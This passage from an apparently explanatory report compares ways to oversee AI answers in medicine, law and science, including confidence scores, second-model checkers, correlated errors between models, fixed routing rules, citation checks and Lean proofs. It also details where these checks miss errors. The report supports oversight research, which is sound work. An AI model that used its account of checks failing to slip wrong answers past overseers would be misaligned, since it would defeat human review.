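People who know these results could reasonably disagree about whether confidence scores are useful for oversight. A sceptic would argue that oversight matters most on questions the overseer can't judge, so a score that fails on specialist questions can't support it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, is more hopeful, arguing that better calibration can improve scalable oversight even if it leads only to "better-than-random decisions about what kind of feedback is useful".

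ARCHES claims only marginal improvements from having an AI system ask for human feedback when it is uncertain, to make better use of people's limited time. This doesn't imply that anyone can safely accept the answers for which the system doesn't ask for feedback.

The hopeful view holds only if the score beats chance on the questions at hand, not just on average. In the earlier example, an expert with time for 200 checks would find 80 errors by picking answers at random. With the AUROC of 0.768 that GPT-6 Sol reached on difficult diagnoses, the expert would find nearly 150. With the average of 0.52 on MedXpertQA, the expert would find about 85, and with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 0.408, fewer than 60, which is worse than having no scores. Overseers need graded answers to tell these cases apart. With 200 graded answers, half right and half wrong, a standard test would detect that an AUROC of 0.6 is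 better than chance only about two times in three.

The people who give the feedback must also be able to correct the answers they receive, which Xu and colleagues' participants mostly could not do. The organisation must treat the remaining answers as unchecked, or it will start the loop described above.

The sceptic's argument holds only if the confidence score fails on specialist questions and the overseer depends on it to accept answers. The score does fail for some models and tests, but not for all. A patient or litigant with a single answer and no expert to consult does depend on the score, but a hospital doesn't if its specialists check a random sample as well as the doubtful cases. Such a hospital can gain from a mediocre score, because the score's errors take up some of the specialists' time but don't by themselves determine which answers the hospital trusts.

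ARCHES illustrates calibration with a story about two people selling investments. Bob promises Alice a 99% chance of doubling her money. She finds that only 65% of the investments he had sold with more than 95% confidence doubled, so she discounts his promise. Charlie makes the same promise but has no track record, and Alice distrusts him because he has done almost no research.

Alice can see whether an investment doubled, and she can tell that Charlie has not done the work. A layperson who asks a chatbot about a legal settlement can't tell without help whether the answer is right or well founded. Someone with legal training would have to grade the chatbot's earlier answers and publish how often they were right.

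## Checks that do not rely on the model's own confidence

Yax et al. and Xi et al. found that a model's confidence may not reveal errors that come from a firmly held misconception. To catch them, an overseer needs evidence from outside the model, such as another model's reaction, a source document or a calculation that anyone can repeat.

### Scoring one model's answer with another

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have a second model read the first model's answer without writing anything itself. For each token of the answer, the second model computes how probable that token was, given the question and the tokens before it. The score, cross-model perplexity, combines these probabilities:

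$$\mathrm{CMP} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_v(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

Here *x* is the question, *y<sub>t</sub>* is token number *t* of an answer with *T* tokens, and *p<sub>v</sub>* is the second model's probability. In one example, Llama-3-8B answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and Qwen2.5-7B assigns that year a low probability. A probability of 2% would give a score of 50, while a probability of 80% would give 1.25. A high score warns that the answer may be wrong. Computing the score doesn't require graded answers or access to the first model's internals.

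All the models tested had eight billion parameters or fewer. On MMLU, the score detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.60 for the entropy of the first model's own probabilities, which measures its uncertainty about each token. On GSM8K's arithmetic problems, the figures were 0.62 and 0.58. On TriviaQA without a passage to read, the first model's entropy did better than the score, at 0.78 against 0.75. With a passage, the second model's entropy was the best signal, but it beat the first model's by only 0.01.

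The next table adds two more expensive signals. It covers only pairs of models whose accuracy differed by more than five points.

| Warning signal | MMLU | TriviaQA with passage | TriviaQA without passage | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second model's surprise (CMP) | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Second model's entropy | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
| Second model gives a different answer | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |
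| First model's ten answers differ in meaning | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |

Having the second model answer the question itself worked better on every set than either score that takes less compute. The 0.898 on GSM8K is probably due in large part to the checkers' skill, since Qwen2.5-7B solved 90% of the problems and some of the models it checked solved fewer than 40%.

### A different family or a stronger checker

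A checker from a different model family may help more than a stronger one, because models with different training may make different mistakes. On MMLU, the AUROC was almost unrelated to how much more accurate the checker was than the model it checked (a correlation of 0.12). The highest AUROC in Gorbett and Jana's selected figures, 0.896, came from OLMo-7B checked by Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size from a different family. But Qwen was also about 15 points more accurate, so this pair doesn't show that diversity alone is enough.

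On TriviaQA, stronger checkers did help (the correlation was 0.63), perhaps because a checker assigns low probability to a false fact only if it has learned the true one. When Qwen2.5-7B checked Mistral-7B, which was about equally accurate, the AUROC was 0.42, worse than chance, while Mistral's own entropy reached 0.85. Gorbett and Jana did not test a checker weaker than the model it checks.

### How often models make the same mistake

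Comparing two models' answers does not reveal an error when both make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on MMLU. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

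Different models also tend to choose the same wrong answers on graduate-level science questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. GPT-4.1 made the same choice as Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 10 of their 14 shared errors, and as Claude Opus 4.7 on 6 of 12. Ding expected only 27% to 38% of shared errors to match by chance, based on how often each model favoured each wrong option. The Opus result could be chance, and some of the shared "errors" may be mistakes in the answer key.

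Multiple-choice tests can hide gaps in knowledge that models share. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that at least one of 52 models correctly answered each of 130 multiple-choice GPQA questions. But if 52 models guessed independently among four options, at least one would almost certainly guess right. When Chen removed the options, every model missed the same 10 of 79 questions (12.7%). No method that picks one of the models' answers can be right on those questions. Patients and litigants seldom supply four options, so the 12.7% figure is closer to their situation, although it is based on few questions and on grading by other models.

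In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) reports less overlap. Four models from different families all gave the same wrong answer on 3.0% of GPQA questions, 14.3% of MMLU-Pro questions and none of 60 competition mathematics problems. However, the panel's majority answer was right on only 37% of the GPQA questions, while the best single model in Chen's test scored 85%. Something in Liu's set-up may have lowered the scores, which makes the 3.0% hard to apply elsewhere.

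The evidence from medicine is mixed. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) found that it was rare for nearly all models to fail on the same question, but it used yes-or-no questions made from MedMCQA, which a guess gets right half the time. In *From Small to Large*, a majority vote of twelve models was no more accurate than the best single model (88.0% against 88.3%). Even the best committee, chosen using the correct answers, reached only 89.4%. Disagreement between models could still be a useful warning when voting doesn't improve the answer. In Demir's test on law, about one in six or seven holdings accepted after two models agreed on the citation was still wrong.

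### Why a more varied panel helps so little

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept shares *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> of all false claims, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the rate is

$$\mathrm{FA} = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 4% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will accept 9.8%. Choosing a second model from another family might lower the correlation to 0.26, which would reduce the rate to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but choosing a second model that accepts only 10% of false claims would reduce it to 6.3%.

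Gorbett and colleagues used probes on 15 open models and five general question sets, and found average correlations of 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims on average, and two from different families both accepted 8.9%. With another type of probe, this rate was slightly higher across families than within them. These results qualify the earlier finding about MMLU, because a model from a different family may rank a small model's answers well and still miss most of the errors that both models share.

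Adding more models runs into the same limit. If *k* models have an average error correlation of *ρ*, they are worth about as much as this many independent ones:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models on judging which of two answers is better, and found that six leading models were equivalent to about 1.9 independent votes. Adding five less accurate open models raised this to 3.8, because their errors overlapped little with those of the leading models. Neither test used specialist questions.

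### Always search, or always ask an expert

An overseer can also ignore confidence and apply a fixed rule, such as requiring a search for sources before every answer. This rule raised an older model's accuracy on MedXpertQA by about 11 points, though it adds a search each time.

Searching can also test an existing answer. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, had a model answer each medical question eight times. On MedQA, 746 questions got the same answer all eight times, and 100 of those answers were wrong. On MedXpertQA, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. The system then looked for evidence against each unanimous answer and asked the model again. Across the tests, the model changed 14.0% to 26.5% of its wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of its right ones. A change is therefore a useful warning, but the model kept roughly three quarters or more of its wrong answers.

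Another rule sends every question of a certain kind to an expert. Suppose a model gets 5% of 700 general questions and 40% of 300 specialist questions wrong, for a total of 155 errors. The table shows how many of these errors an expert would find, assuming the confidence scores follow the same normal curves as in the earlier triage example.

| How the expert chooses answers | Errors found in 100 reviews | Errors found in 300 reviews |
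|---|---|---|
| At random | 16 | 47 |
| Specialist questions only | 40 | 120 |
| Lowest confidence first, AUROC 0.6 | 25 | 64 |
| Lowest confidence first, AUROC 0.8 | 53 | 105 |

If reviewers have time for all 300 specialist questions, the rule finds more errors than even a good confidence score, which would need an AUROC of about 0.86 to match it. The good score finds more when there is time for only 100 reviews. At ten minutes per review, applying the rule in full takes 50 hours, 30 of them spent on correct answers, and misses the 35 errors on general questions. The two approaches can also be combined. If confidence had an AUROC of 0.7 among the specialist questions, reviewing the 100 least confident answers to those questions would find about 59 errors.

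The rule needs only a rough error rate for each field, which takes far fewer graded answers than calibrating a score. Routing by difficulty requires a sign of difficulty that doesn't come from the model's confidence. For example, a law firm could send a lawyer every question about a recently amended statute.

In published tests, a weak confidence score added little. Chen used the consistency of GPT-5-nano's outputs to decide which questions to pass to Claude Opus 4.8. Accuracy was 12.1 points higher than when questions were passed on at random for the same budget. When Chen added noise to the score until its AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.51, the advantage shrank to 1.2 points. In Ding's test on GPQA, sending doubtful questions to a more expensive model gave at most 36% accuracy, while always using the mid-priced model gave 40%. The most expensive model was no more accurate than the mid-priced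 one, so passing questions to it did not help.

A fixed rule can also protect someone who asks only one question. For example, "Ask a lawyer before reopening a settled case" requires no confidence score. But Dela Torre had asked a lawyer, so the rule would also have needed to specify whose answer to accept.

### Following a citation and asking the opposite question

A layperson can check whether a cited source exists, is in force and contains the quoted words, which catches many errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access on expert-reviewed questions. Only about half of the legal provisions the models cited were correct. The others were the wrong provision or did not exist. The best model answered 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for the correctness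 of its written answers. Answers that scored higher for relevance tended to score lower for correctness, so a reader can't judge correctness by whether a reply seems to address the question.

As with court decisions, a layperson can easily check whether a provision exists but may not notice that a real provision is the wrong one.

Someone who knows nothing about a subject can also look for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge pairs of claims of which exactly one was true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models both accept both claims, even an overseer who knows no arithmetic can tell that they are wrong about one. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this check exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted, depending on the question set. It missed the rest because at least one of the models had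 rejected the true claim while accepting the false one. Passing the check is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right.

### Small checks with a known chance of failing

A chatbot can also help someone check a long argument one step at a time. This is only safe if a false claim has a known chance of failing each check, however persuasive the replies are. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, describe a procedure with this property and illustrate it with a conference schedule that a model says has no conflicts:

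1. The organiser fixes the schedule and lists every requirement, for instance that Lee's two sessions must not overlap.
2. The organiser draws one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records.
3. If the check fails, the organiser rejects the schedule.
4. If it passes, the organiser multiplies a running score, which starts at 1, by 1/*r*, where *r* is the highest chance that a false claim would pass.
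5. The organiser accepts the schedule once the score reaches 1/*δ*, and rejects it if time runs out first.

The chance of accepting a false claim is then at most *δ*. People make mistakes, so Zhang and colleagues include them in the calculation:

$$r = 1 - c\,(1-q)$$

Here *q* is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and *c* is the lowest chance that the person does the check correctly. If there are 20 requirements and a bad schedule may break only one, *q* is 0.95. Even a person who does every check correctly would need 59 passed checks to bring *δ* down to 5%. Checking every requirement once takes only 20 checks, so random checks are a poor choice here.

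These checks work better when each one is likely to expose an error. Suppose a model gives *C* as the product of two large tables of numbers, *A* and *B*. Instead of redoing the multiplication, a person can pick a random column of zeros and ones, *v*, and test whether *A*(*Bv*) equals *Cv*. If *C* is wrong, each test has at least an even chance of exposing it. Under Zhang and colleagues' assumptions about human error, five such tests limit the chance of accepting a wrong result to 3.3%, compared with 6.2% for one full multiplication by hand. However, a correct result is guaranteed only a 91% chance of passing all five tests, compared with 94% for the full multiplication. If the full multiplication is half as demanding as they assumed, its 6.2% limit falls to 3.4%.

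The study had no human participants. A second model played the human in simulations on GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, and the answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not others. Few specialist answers come with a complete list of requirements. A patient could confirm that ten statements in the explanation of a diagnosis are true and still have no more reason to trust the diagnosis, because a wrong one might fit all ten.

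### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, a computer can check every step of a proof. People or models can write theorems and proofs in the programming language Lean, whose checker accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. The check doesn't depend on the model's confidence or on the reader's ability to follow the argument.

In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, solved problem 728 on a public list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They produced a proof in Lean. But Erdős had misstated the question. Lean cannot work out what he meant, so mathematicians had to do that before anyone could tell whether a proof answered his question.

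Zhang and colleagues likewise warn that a formal theorem may not match the claim it is supposed to express. For example, someone may want a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the formal version says only that it is the sum of two numbers, Lean will accept a one-line proof of that true statement, but the proof won't establish the original claim. A contradictory assumption is just as bad, because anything can be proved from it. A person must therefore read the formal statement, the definitions it uses and any added axioms. These are usually much shorter than the proof, but reading them takes some knowledge of both Lean and the subject.

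### Which questions have a check

The table sorts some typical questions by who can check the answer.

| Field | A layperson can check | An expert can check | No prompt check exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Whether a guideline contains the quoted dose | Whether the guideline fits this patient | Which of two diagnoses is right when the evidence supports both |
| Law | Whether a decision or statute exists and contains the quoted words | Whether it supports the claim and still applies | How a divided court will rule |
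| Science | Whether a program passes given tests, or Lean accepts a proof | Whether the formal statement or the experiment matches the question | A result known only from one laboratory's unpublished work |

Some questions can be settled only later, when a disease progresses, a court rules or another laboratory repeats the experiment. The overseer may have to act before then. In the meantime, a second model can offer only another opinion, and an expert can say how uncertain the answer is but cannot settle it.
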